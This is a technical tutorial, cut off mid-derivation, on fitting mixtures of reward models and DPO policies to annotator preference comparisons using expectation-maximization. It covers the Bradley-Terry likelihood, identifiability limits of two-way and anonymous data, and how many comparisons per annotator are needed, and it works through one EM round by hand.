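# Fitting mixtures of reward models and policies to unlabeled preference comparisons with expectation-maximization

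## Comparisons, hidden annotator types and the EM algorithm

In preference learning, a part of language-model training, developers show people two or more responses to the same prompt, record which one they choose, and adjust the model toward responses like the chosen ones. Most methods assume that everyone chooses by the same standard. A preference mixture instead divides the population into K hidden groups, called types, and gives each type its own model of what makes a response good. The data seldom include each person's type, so the method has to infer both the types and their models from the recorded choices.

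Expectation-maximization (EM) is a statistical procedure for this kind of problem. It alternates between estimating the probability that each person belongs to each type, given the current models, and refitting the models using those probabilities. Applying EM to language-model data first requires several components, starting with a formula that assigns a probability to each choice.

### From choices to scores

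A comparison records which of two responses to a prompt a person, the annotator, chose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator picks the second answer, but the record does not show whether the reason was the correct name, the full sentence or the caution.

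The standard way to connect such choices to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

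The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have rewards 2 and 1, the first wins about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, so choices can only determine differences in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

The Bradley-Terry model places all responses to a prompt on one scale from worst to best, so it cannot reproduce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, attribute this to the model having only n−1 free parameters to match the n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities among n items.

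A reward model is a network that computes $r(x,y)$. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and attach a small layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, each comparison contributes the loss

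$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 for a reward gap of 1 in the right direction and 1.31 for the same gap in the wrong direction. If the developers freeze the network and train only the last layer, the fit reduces to a logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors (each 4,096 numbers long for the LLaMA 7B model). This problem is easy, and any local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, but that no longer holds when there are several annotator types.

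### DPO, or the reward hidden in a policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the reward model to train the language model itself, called the policy because it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response. They look for a policy that earns high reward without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before preference training. A coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away.

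Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The trade-off between reward and distance has a known best solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

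The last term is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is an implied reward for any policy: $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implied reward, $\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on it directly:

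$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y_w) - \hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, so the difference in log-ratios is log 4. The implied chance of the recorded choice is 80% with $\beta = 1$ and about 53% with $\beta = 0.1$. With a small $\beta$, the policy therefore has to move far from the reference to account for a strong preference.

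A policy, like a reward model, gives a probability to each recorded choice. EM requires only this of the models it fits, so the rest of the argument applies to both.

### What one model learns from two groups

Take a prompt with a short response A and a detailed response B. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly favor short answers, with a reward gap of 1 for A. The other 30% want detail and are firm about it, with a gap of 4 for B. The first group picks A 73.1% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time. In the pooled data A wins

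$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517$$

of the comparisons. Now fit one model. If A wins a share $p$ of the comparisons and the model gives A a probability $q$, the average loss is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = p$. So the best single model gives A a 51.7% chance, a reward gap of 0.07. That is close to indifference, and nobody in the population is indifferent.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive the same result for any number of groups in *MaxMin-RLHF*, a method for fitting several reward models. A single reward model's loss is lowest when its choice probabilities equal the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. They also prove a lower bound on the distance between the single model's parameters and those of a given group, which grows as the group's share shrinks, other things being equal. In their test on movie reviews,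 a majority favored positive sentiment and a minority favored concise text. The model they trained on the pooled choices wrote very positive reviews and ignored concision.

The averaging result holds exactly when the model can represent the averaged probabilities, as it always can for one pair. With three or more responses, an average of several Bradley-Terry models need not be a Bradley-Terry model. When it isn't, the single fit is only the closest available compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this compromise follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives on average.

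A Borda winner can differ from the response with the highest average reward. In the example, the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favors B, while the fitted model very slightly favors A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes this point about DPO: with mixed users, the DPO objective is not the average reward, and no method can learn that average from anonymous choices. The average may not be the right target, though, because Bradley-Terry rewards measure how consistently people choose, and reading a gap of 4 as caring four times as much as a gap of 1 takes an extra assumption. Anonymous data on this pair can supply only the pooled 51.7% preference for A, and a population of nearly indifferent people would produce the same figure.

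### Types and the mixture likelihood

Some models of disagreement use a single reward function and give each annotator a positive reliability number that multiplies the reward differences. This works well enough for careless annotators but not for the example above, where two careful groups want different things, because a positive multiplier never reverses an ordering.

A mixture gives each type $k$ its own reward $r_k$ (or its own policy, with the implied reward in that role). It also gives each type a mixture weight $\eta_k$, the type's share of the population, and the weights add up to one. Suppose annotator $i$ made $m_i$ comparisons, and write $p_{ijk}$ for the probability that type $k$'s model gives to the choice this annotator made in comparison $j$. The probability of everything the annotator did is then

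$$L_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ijk}$$

The product over comparisons is inside the sum over types because each annotator has one type and keeps it from one comparison to the next. If someone in the example faces three such pairs, with the same reward gaps each time, the mixture gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.269³ + 0.3 × 0.982³, or about 0.30, that they pick the detailed response every time. If the type were drawn afresh for every comparison, the probability would be 0.483³, or about 0.11. The mixture uses the correlation between choices by the same person, which cannot be seen in the pooled data.

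The formula depends on two assumptions, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024), which introduces an EM version of DPO, states both. The first is that an annotator's choices are independent of one another given the annotator's type. The second is that prompts do not depend on type, so they carry no information about it. The second assumption is reasonable when the developers assign prompts at random, but less so when people write their own, since someone who asks only about code may also want a different kind of answer.

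### How EM gets around the sum

The fit should make the whole dataset as probable as possible, which means maximizing the log-likelihood, the sum of $\log L_i$ over annotators:

$$\ell = \sum_i \log \sum_{k} \eta_k \prod_j p_{ijk}$$

If the types were known, each annotator would have a single term in place of the inner sum, and the logarithm would turn the product into a sum. The problem would then split into K ordinary preference fits and a count of the annotators of each type, which gives the weights. With hidden types, the logarithm stays outside the inner sum, so the best change to one type's model depends on how well every other type explains the same annotators. Gradient ascent can still be run directly on $\ell$, but each step involves all K models at once.

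EM fills in the missing types provisionally, then solves the easier problem in which they are known. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) named the method and gave its general theory in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, noting that others had proposed it many times for special cases. Their opening example, which can be worked by hand, has 197 animals in four categories with counts 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model with one unknown number $\pi$ gives these categories the probabilities $1/2 + \pi/4$, $(1-\pi)/4$, $(1-\pi)/4$ and $\pi/4$.

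The first category combines a part with probability 1/2 and a part with probability π/4, and we can't observe how many of its 125 animals belong to each. If we guess π = 0.5, the second part makes up a fifth of the category, or 25 animals. We then treat 25 as a real count. This gives 97 animals in cells whose probabilities depend on π, of which 25 + 34 = 59 are in cells with probability π/4, so the new estimate of π is 59/97, or 0.608. Repeating the two steps gives 0.624, then 0.626, and the estimates converge to the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.6268. After the first few rounds, each round reduces the remaining error to about 13% of its previous size.

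In a preference mixture the missing information is each annotator's type. The first half of a round, the E-step, applies Bayes' rule to the current models and weights:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j p_{ijk}}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j p_{ij\ell}}$$

The responsibility $\gamma_{ik}$ is the estimated probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$. In the running example, one choice of the detailed response raises the probability of the detail-loving type from 30% to 61%, and three such choices raise it to 95%.

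The second half, the M-step, holds the responsibilities fixed and looks for new models and weights that maximize

$$Q = \sum_i \sum_k \gamma_{ik}\Big[\log \eta_k + \sum_j \log p_{ijk}\Big]$$

In the M-step objective, the logarithm applies to each comparison's probability, so the mixture weights can be fitted separately from the models, and models that share no parameters can be fitted separately from each other. Each type gets an ordinary Bradley-Terry or DPO fit, with each annotator's comparisons weighted by that annotator's responsibility for the type.

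It is not obvious that solving this substitute problem helps with the original one. The reason it does is a lower bound. Take any set of non-negative numbers $q_{ik}$ that add up to one over the types. Multiplying and dividing by them changes nothing, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log \sum_k \eta_k \prod_j p_{ijk} = \log \sum_k q_{ik}\,\frac{\eta_k \prod_j p_{ijk}}{q_{ik}} \;\ge\; \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{\eta_k \prod_j p_{ijk}}{q_{ik}}$$

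The two sides are equal when the fraction has the same value for every type, and that happens exactly when $q_{ik}$ is the responsibility $\gamma_{ik}$. Write $F(\gamma,\theta)$ for the right-hand side summed over annotators, with $\theta$ standing for all the models and weights. The E-step makes $F$ touch the log-likelihood at the current $\theta$. The M-step then raises $F$, since $F$ and $Q$ differ only by a term that does not involve $\theta$. One round gives

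$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; F(\gamma,\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; F(\gamma,\theta_{\text{old}}) \;=\; \ell(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

so the log-likelihood cannot fall.

The middle step requires only that the new parameters be no worse on $Q$ than the old ones. Dempster and colleagues call a procedure that meets this weaker requirement a generalized EM algorithm, and prove that the likelihood never falls under it either. This matters for language models because nobody trains a large network to the exact maximum in every round, and some gradient steps that increase $Q$ are enough.

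EM guarantees that the log-likelihood never falls as long as no M-step lowers $Q$ over the full dataset. Gradient steps on small batches can break this condition, because they improve $Q$ only on average and can overshoot. If the log-likelihood drops from one round to the next, either an M-step lowered $Q$ or the code has a bug. The guarantee covers only the training data, so a rising log-likelihood is not evidence that the types will predict anyone's next choice. The log-likelihood can also level off at a poor solution, and the starting values determine which solution it reaches.

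## What the data must contain for types to be recovered

EM can run correctly and still return types that the data do not support. Suppose each annotator compares the same two responses, A and B, once, and 60% choose A. If EM starts with two equally common types that choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, their average is already 60%, so the first round changes nothing and the fit stops there. The same happens if EM starts at 0.7 and 0.5. Both fits reach the highest possible likelihood, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not help choose between them.

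A model is identifiable when only one setting of its parameters (for a mixture, up to renaming the types) fits unlimited data of a given kind. Whether a preference mixture is identifiable depends mostly on how many choices each annotator makes and how many responses each choice involves, but also on whether the records show which choices came from the same annotator.

### Whether a type belongs to an annotator or to a comparison

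The mixture likelihood in the previous section gives each annotator one type for good. Fitting it requires an annotator ID on every comparison, though a pseudonymous code will do, because EM only uses it to group the choices. The alternative is to attach a type to each comparison separately. With one index $j$ running over all comparisons in the dataset, the likelihood becomes

$$\prod_{j} \sum_{k} \eta_k\, p_{jk}$$

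The sum over types is now inside the product over comparisons, so shuffling the annotator IDs would not change the likelihood. Fang and colleagues use the same formula for a single comparison, a weighted average of several Bradley-Terry models, and call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". If every annotator contributes only one comparison, the annotator-level and comparison-level likelihoods are identical.

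Whether to assign a type to each annotator or to each comparison depends on the population. Someone may want short answers at work and long ones about a hobby, and a single type per annotator would merge these standards. But treating every comparison as unrelated discards a lot of information, and developers can often group choices by conversation instead. A sensible default is to assign one type to the largest group of choices over which a person's standard plausibly stays fixed. It makes sense to record annotator and conversation IDs in any case, since developers can ignore them later but can't reconstruct them.

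A single comparison is also weak evidence about a type. If two equally common types choose A with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, one answer raises the responsibility of the type more likely to give it from 0.5 to only 0.7. Comparison-level methods can therefore end up with responsibilities close to uniform, a problem that comes up again with Mix-DPO.

### One two-way choice per annotator

The clearest negative result comes from Chidambaram and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the statistics and machine-learning conference AISTATS in 2026. They assume that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance, informativeness and style:

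$$r(x,y) = b^\top \psi(x,y)$$

The vector $\psi$ holds the features and $b$ holds the annotator's weights, which vary from person to person. Suppose half the population has weights $b$ and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, $-b$. Write $d$ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the share choosing the first response is

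$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(b^\top d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-b^\top d) = \tfrac12$$

This holds for every pair and every $b$, so a population split over detail, one split over formality and one that answers at random would all produce the same records.

An exact half-and-half split may look like a special case, but the problem is more general. The function $\sigma(z) - \tfrac12$ is odd, meaning that flipping the sign of $z$ flips the sign of the result. If a share $f(b)$ of the population has weights $b$ and a share $f(-b)$ has the opposite weights, together they contribute

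$$\tfrac12\big[f(b)+f(-b)\big] + \big[f(b)-f(-b)\big]\big(\sigma(b^\top d)-\tfrac12\big)$$

to the share choosing the first response. The first term is the same for every pair, so only the difference between the two shares affects how choices vary from pair to pair. Whatever is symmetric in the distribution of preferences is invisible.

For example, suppose 70% of people have weights $b$ and 30% have $-b$. The first response wins with probability $0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(b^\top d)$. The formula is the same if 40% have weights $b$ and 60% are indifferent, or if 55% have $b$, 15% have $-b$ and 30% are indifferent. With one comparison per person, an analyst could not tell whether the opposed minority made up 30% of the population, 15% or none of it.

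Economists have long used the same model, called random coefficients logit, to describe how consumers choose between products. *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Bajari, Fox and colleagues, 2009) shows that choices between two options directly determine only the odd moments of $b$. These include the average weight on each feature, but not the variances or the correlations between weights. The proof therefore assumes that the weights on different features are statistically independent, so that even moments follow from ratios of odd ones. Annotator types usually violate this assumption, because a type is a set of tastes that occur together.

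Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons are insufficient regardless of dataset size, which is a little stronger than their counterexample supports. If no one in the population is indifferent or has preferences exactly opposite to someone else's, no preferences cancel out in the choice data. Any other population that produced the same choices would then have to include all of these people in the same proportions, leaving no room for anyone else. With enough variation in the features and bounded weights, single two-way choices would therefore identify the distribution in principle. This helps little in practice, because a few indifferent annotators are enough to prevent identification.

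### What anonymous comparisons cannot determine

A dataset without annotator IDs has the same limits as one where each person answers once. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves, without assuming linear rewards, that no method can learn average rewards from anonymous choices, or even the ranking by average reward.

Suppose we multiply the rewards of everyone in any population by 10, then make this group 10% of a new population in which the other 90% are indifferent. The average rewards stay the same, but choices move toward coin flips. If everyone originally had a reward gap of 1 in favor of A, A's win rate falls from 73% to 55%. With a factor of 100 and a 1% group, it falls to 50.5%.

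The paper calls the ranking learnable if some algorithm beats chance by a fixed margin using a number of comparisons that depends only on that margin and the average rewards. As the factor grows, the answers to that many comparisons become indistinguishable from random ones, so the algorithm would have to recover the original ranking from random answers with better than chance probability. The same argument applies to every possible ranking, and no algorithm can beat chance on all of them when the answers are random.

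Another construction in the paper shows the ambiguity at a fixed win rate. Half the annotators prefer A to B with probability $\tfrac23 + \tau$ and the other half with probability $\tfrac23 - \tau$, so A wins two-thirds of the comparisons for any $\tau$. The average reward gap between A and B is 0.69 when $\tau = 0$ and about 1.41 when $\tau = 0.3$, and it grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches one-third.

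The paper also shows that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of the reward gap across annotators, a measure of how much they disagree, from anonymous data. An M-estimator is a method that minimizes a sum of losses, one per comparison. Most model training methods are of this kind. With enough data, the sum depends on the choices only through the pooled win rates, which are the same for every value of $\tau$ above.

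These results about averages and variances also apply to mixtures. Anyone who recovered every type's reward model and mixture weight could compute the average reward. Anonymous data can't determine that average in general, so it can't determine the types in general either. The paper notes that identifying the types in EM-DPO takes additional assumptions.

Bajari and colleagues do recover average weights from two-way choices, but under different assumptions. They assume linear rewards and features that vary continuously, so they can look at pairs of responses that are almost identical. For such pairs the logistic function is nearly a straight line, and its slope gives the average weight. In the population with a factor of 100, the straight part of the curve is a hundred times narrower. An analyst with unlimited data could still find it, but larger factors require closer pairs and more comparisons.

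### What a third option adds

Asking each annotator to choose one of three responses removes the symmetry. Suppose type 1 assigns rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to responses A, B and C, and type 2 assigns −1, 0 and 1. Under the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator chooses each response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward the annotator's type assigns to it.

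| Response | Type 1 chooses | Type 2 chooses | Half of each type | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.5% | 9.0% | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| B | 24.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| C | 9.0% | 66.5% | 37.8% | 33.3% |

In two-way comparisons, both populations split 50–50 on every pair. With three options, the divided population chooses the middle response, B, less often, because people on each side have a favorite that isn't B. B's share falls as their preferences get stronger, and is 11.7% if the rewards are 2, 0 and −2.

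Choices from one set of three responses don't settle whether the population has more than one type. A single type whose reward for B is 0.43 lower than for A and C would produce the same 37.8%, 24.5% and 37.8%. But that type would choose A over B 61% of the time in a two-way comparison, while the divided population would do so 50% of the time. Ruling out a single type requires either other comparisons or a reward model that limits how one person's rewards for different responses can vary. The linear model does this because each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, so it can't be higher at both ends of a feature than in the middle.

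Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, the journal version of the working paper by Bajari and colleagues, prove the general result. Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for language models. The distribution of $b$ is identifiable, with no assumption about its shape, if four conditions hold:

- The absolute moments $m_l$ of $b$ (the average of its length raised to the power $l$) are finite and satisfy the Carleman condition, $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l} = \infty$. This keeps them from growing so fast that two different distributions could share all of them.
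- The feature vectors of the responses vary over an open set around zero, which can be very small.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- Each choice involves at least three options.

One choice per person is enough if there are infinitely many people. The working paper's proof recovers the moments of $b$ one order at a time. If a response has appeal $a$ to a given person and is shown alongside $J$ neutral ones, the person chooses it with probability $e^a/(J+e^a)$. The first derivative of this function at zero gives the average of $b$, the second gives the averages of squares and products, and so on, but each derivative gives its moments only if it is not zero.

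The second derivative at zero is $(J^2-J)/(J+1)^3$. It is zero with one neutral alternative, which is the blind spot of two-way comparisons, and 2/27 with two. Bajari and colleagues show that a higher derivative can be zero only if $J$ is a root of a polynomial whose first and last coefficients are 1 or −1. The only positive whole number that can be a root of such a polynomial is 1, so no derivative is zero with two or more neutral alternatives.

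The first condition, Carleman's, is the easiest to meet because it holds for any bounded set of weights, including K types with finite weights. The theorem is stated for smooth densities, but the moment argument also works for K separate points. Bajari and colleagues require continuous features, and as of 2009 they knew of no work on identifying a distribution of weights on discrete ones, such as whether a response refuses the request. Responses from a system already adapted to the user would break independence, as would the self-written prompts mentioned earlier. Chidambaram and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards as an open question.

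The result also depends on the exact form of the three-way choice model. Fang and colleagues explain that this model assumes adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others, which critics have often called too restrictive. If real annotators avoid the middle of three answers for some other reason, an EM fit would attribute that pattern to opposed types.

Identifiability also doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. Bajari and colleagues warn that the estimation problem may be ill-posed, with very different distributions producing almost the same choices. In the example with rewards 1, 0 and −1, it takes about 250 annotators to detect, at three standard errors, that B's share is below one third. With rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, B's share is 30.7%, and the same test takes about 2,900. In Chidambaram and colleagues' simulated personality data with one opposed pair of types, three-way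 choices did better overall than two-way choices.

### What a second answer from the same annotator adds

Annotator IDs solve the same problem with ordinary two-way comparisons. Suppose half the population chooses A with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, so the pooled win rate is 50%. If each person answers two questions that depend on the same taste, their two answers agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, compared with 0.5 in an indifferent population. About 70 annotators are enough to detect the difference at three standard errors. With only one answer per person, no number of annotators would be enough.

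Asking each person two questions takes fewer answers than the three-way question, at least by this rough standard. In the table above, the two types choose A over C with probabilities of 88% and 12%, so one person's answers to two questions like that agree 79% of the time. Detecting this agreement takes about 27 people answering twice, or 54 answers, compared with 250 three-way choices. The two questions should use different prompts, because someone who recognizes a repeated question may repeat the earlier answer, which breaks the assumption that answers are independent given the type.

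*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses the same information in a different way. The method trains a model on pairs of comparisons by the same person to predict the chance that both go a given way. Evaluating it with the same comparison in both slots gives $J_1$, the chance that one person would choose the second response twice, and $J_2$, the chance that the person would choose it once and then reverse. The variance of the reward gap across people is then estimated as

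$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward gap and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. No one has to answer the same question twice, because the model generalizes from pairs of different questions.

In the 0.8 and 0.2 example, $J_1 = 0.34$ and $J_2 = 0.16$, so the numerator is 0.09 and the estimate is 1.44. The true variance is 1.92, since the gaps are 1.39 and −1.39. The formula treats the logistic function as a straight line around the average gap, so it understates strong disagreement. It also measures only the size of the disagreement and does not identify the types.

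Two answers per person are not enough to recover the types themselves. A population in which 36% choose A with probability 0.9 and 64% choose it with probability 0.275 has the same 50% win rate and 68% agreement as a population split evenly between probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A third answer separates them. The chance of choosing A all three times is 27.6% in the uneven population and 26.0% in the even one. Detecting such a small gap takes many annotators.

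### Whether the requirement grows with the reward model

Chidambaram and colleagues consider many two-way comparisons per person but set this option aside as impractical. They prove that a person's weights can be recovered if the feature differences in that person's comparisons span all $d$ dimensions, and conclude that the number of comparisons per person must scale with the number of parameters in the reward model. A linear model on the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B would need at least 4,096 comparisons from each annotator.

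This claim is right about estimating each person's own weights, and even too optimistic, because the proof takes the person's choice probabilities as known, while a real annotator gives one answer per question. With exactly 4,096 independent comparisons, for any pattern of answers, some set of weights would fit it, and the likelihood would keep rising as the weights grew toward infinity. A stable estimate requires many more comparisons or strong prior assumptions.

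A mixture of K types needs much less data from each annotator, because people of the same type share a reward model and no one's reward weights have to be estimated from their own answers alone. Suppose each annotator answers $m$ questions, and each type chooses A with its own fixed probability on all of them. The data then determine only the first $m$ moments of the distribution of that probability across people. A distribution on K points has $2K-1$ unknowns, K probabilities and $K-1$ free mixture weights, so recovering the types takes at least $2K-1$ answers per annotator.

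With $K$ types, $2K-1$ answers per annotator are also enough. Two distributions on $K$ points each involve at most $2K$ distinct values between them. If their moments agree up to order $2K-1$, the differences between their weights at those values satisfy $2K$ linear equations, one for each moment and one because each distribution sums to one. The only solution is zero, so the distributions are the same. Two types therefore need three answers per annotator, three types need five and four types need seven, whatever the size of the reward model.

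The questions don't have to be equivalent. With two types, write $\Delta_j$ for the difference between their probabilities of choosing the first response in question $j$. Across annotators, the answers to questions $j$ and $k$ have covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{jk} = \eta_1\eta_2\,\Delta_j\Delta_k$$

With three questions, the three pairwise covariances determine the relative sizes of the three differences, and the joint distribution of all three answers then determines the mixture weights. This works only if the types differ on all three questions, because a question on which they agree has $\Delta_j = 0$ and provides no information about the types.

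The size of the reward model still affects what the dataset as a whole must contain. Together, the comparisons must cover the features well enough to fit K reward models, but different annotators can supply different parts. Their question sets should overlap, or the reward model should be simple enough to link them, so that "type 1" refers to the same group across all the question sets. Three answers per annotator is the minimum when the number of annotators is unlimited, and the example above shows how slowly evidence can accumulate at that minimum.

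These arguments cover types with a fixed probability for each question. Fang and colleagues list several papers on when mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are identifiable and on mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, which extend Bradley-Terry to rankings of several items. The counting argument alone shows that, when K is fixed, the number of comparisons per person needn't grow with the size of the reward model.

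### How many comparisons to plan for

Recovering the types and placing each annotator in the right one are separate goals, and the second usually takes more data per person. Suppose two equally common types choose the first response with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Each answer multiplies the odds between the types by 7/3 or 3/7. For someone who belongs to the first type, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

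$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.3} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.34$$

per comparison. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the types' answers, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or 2.94 nats, so reaching it takes about nine comparisons on average.

| The types' chances of choosing the first response | Nats per comparison | Comparisons for 95%, on average |
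|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.08 | 37 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.34 | 9 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.76 | 2 |

If two equally common types choose a given response with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, it takes nine comparisons on average to identify an annotator's type with 95% confidence. But only 46% of annotators have reached that confidence after nine comparisons, and for about 10% the more probable type is the wrong one. Reducing that error to 5% takes about 15 comparisons. Rare types need more evidence. Members of a type with a mixture weight of 10% start with odds of 1 to 9 that they belong to it, and need about 16 comparisons on average to reach 95%.

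These figures hold only if every comparison separates the types. If only one in four does, the number of comparisons needed rises from nine to about 35. Developers can reduce that number by asking every annotator some questions on which people are known to disagree. To find such questions, they need a pilot in which annotators answer the same question more than once, because a pooled win rate near 50% may only mean that annotators have no preference.

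## Fitting K reward models

When every comparison has an annotator ID and each annotator has supplied several comparisons, fitting runs ordinary reward-model training inside a loop. The loop needs K reward models and a table of responsibilities with one row per annotator and one column per type.

### The loop

There are $N$ annotators. The K models must start out different. If they were identical, each annotator's responsibilities would equal the mixture weights, every model would receive the same update, and the types would never separate. The mixture weights usually start at 1/K. Each round has six steps.

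1. Run all K models over every comparison, without computing gradients. With $g_{ijk} = r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)$ for the reward gap, store the log-probability of the recorded choice, $\log p_{ijk} = -\log(1+e^{-g_{ijk}})$.
2. Add these up for each annotator and type: $s_{ik} = \log \eta_k + \sum_j \log p_{ijk}$.
3. Find each annotator's largest score, $M_i = \max_k s_{ik}$, and compute the responsibilities $\gamma_{ik} = e^{s_{ik}-M_i} \big/ \sum_l e^{s_{il}-M_i}$.
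4. Record the log-likelihood, $\ell = \sum_i \big[M_i + \log \sum_k e^{s_{ik}-M_i}\big]$.
5. Set each mixture weight to the average responsibility, $\eta_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}$.
6. Refit each reward model by gradient descent on the weighted Bradley-Terry loss, $-\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log \sigma(g_{ijk})$, with the responsibilities held constant.

The loop ends when $\ell$ has almost stopped rising.

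Steps 1 to 3 use logarithms because the product in Bayes' rule can get too small for a computer to store. If an annotator has made 150 comparisons and a type gives each choice a probability of 0.5, the product is about $7 \times 10^{-46}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. If this happens for every type, the responsibility is zero divided by zero. The sum of the logarithms is −104, which is easy to store. Subtracting $M_i$ makes the largest exponential equal to 1, so the denominator can't be zero. Step 1 computes the log-probability directly from the reward gap for the same reason. In 16-bit half precision, the logistic function of a gap of −18 rounds to zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

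The rule in step 5 comes from the part of $Q$ that contains the mixture weights, $\sum_k \big(\sum_i \gamma_{ik}\big) \log \eta_k$. Maximizing this term while the weights sum to one makes each weight proportional to its type's total responsibility. The average is over annotators, not comparisons, so someone who made 500 comparisons counts once in $\eta_k$. All 500 comparisons still enter the loss in step 6, so a few prolific annotators can dominate a rare type's reward model.

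If step 6 takes one gradient step over the full dataset before recomputing the responsibilities, the procedure is plain gradient ascent on $\ell$, because the gradient of $\ell$ is the responsibility-weighted sum of the gradients of $\log p_{ijk}$. EM differs only in keeping the responsibilities fixed for longer, which saves passes over the data.

Large networks can memorize an annotator's choices, a problem that the classical theory doesn't cover. A reward model that has done so assigns those choices a high probability in the next E-step, whether or not the type suits the annotator, so early and nearly arbitrary assignments can become fixed. To reduce this problem, developers can train on part of each annotator's comparisons and compute the responsibilities from the rest. The log-likelihood is then no longer guaranteed to rise, so they have to track it on held-out data.

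### One round by hand

Suppose length is the only feature, each comparison pairs a response with one that is one unit longer, and type $k$'s reward is $w_k$ times length. Type $k$ then chooses the longer response with probability $\sigma(w_k)$. The reward weights start at 1 and −0.5, which give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.378, and the two mixture weights are equal. Annotators A, B and C each make five comparisons.

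| Annotator | Chose the longer | Log-probability, type 1 | Log-probability, type 2 | Responsibility of type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | −2.566 | −4.370 | 0.859 |
| B | 1 of 5 | −5.566 | −2.870 | 0.063 |
| C | 3 of 5 | −3.566 | −3.870 | 0.575 |

For A, type 1's entry is 4 log 0.731 + log 0.269 = −2.566. Adding log 0.5 to both entries gives scores of −3.259 and −5.064. Subtracting the larger score from both and exponentiating gives 1 and 0.165, so type 1's responsibility for A is 1/1.165 = 0.859. A's log-likelihood is −3.259 + log 1.165 = −3.107.

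The new mixture weight of type 1 is (0.859 + 0.063 + 0.575)/3 = 0.499. With one feature and equal length gaps, the weighted loss is lowest when $\sigma(w_1)$ equals the weighted share of longer choices:

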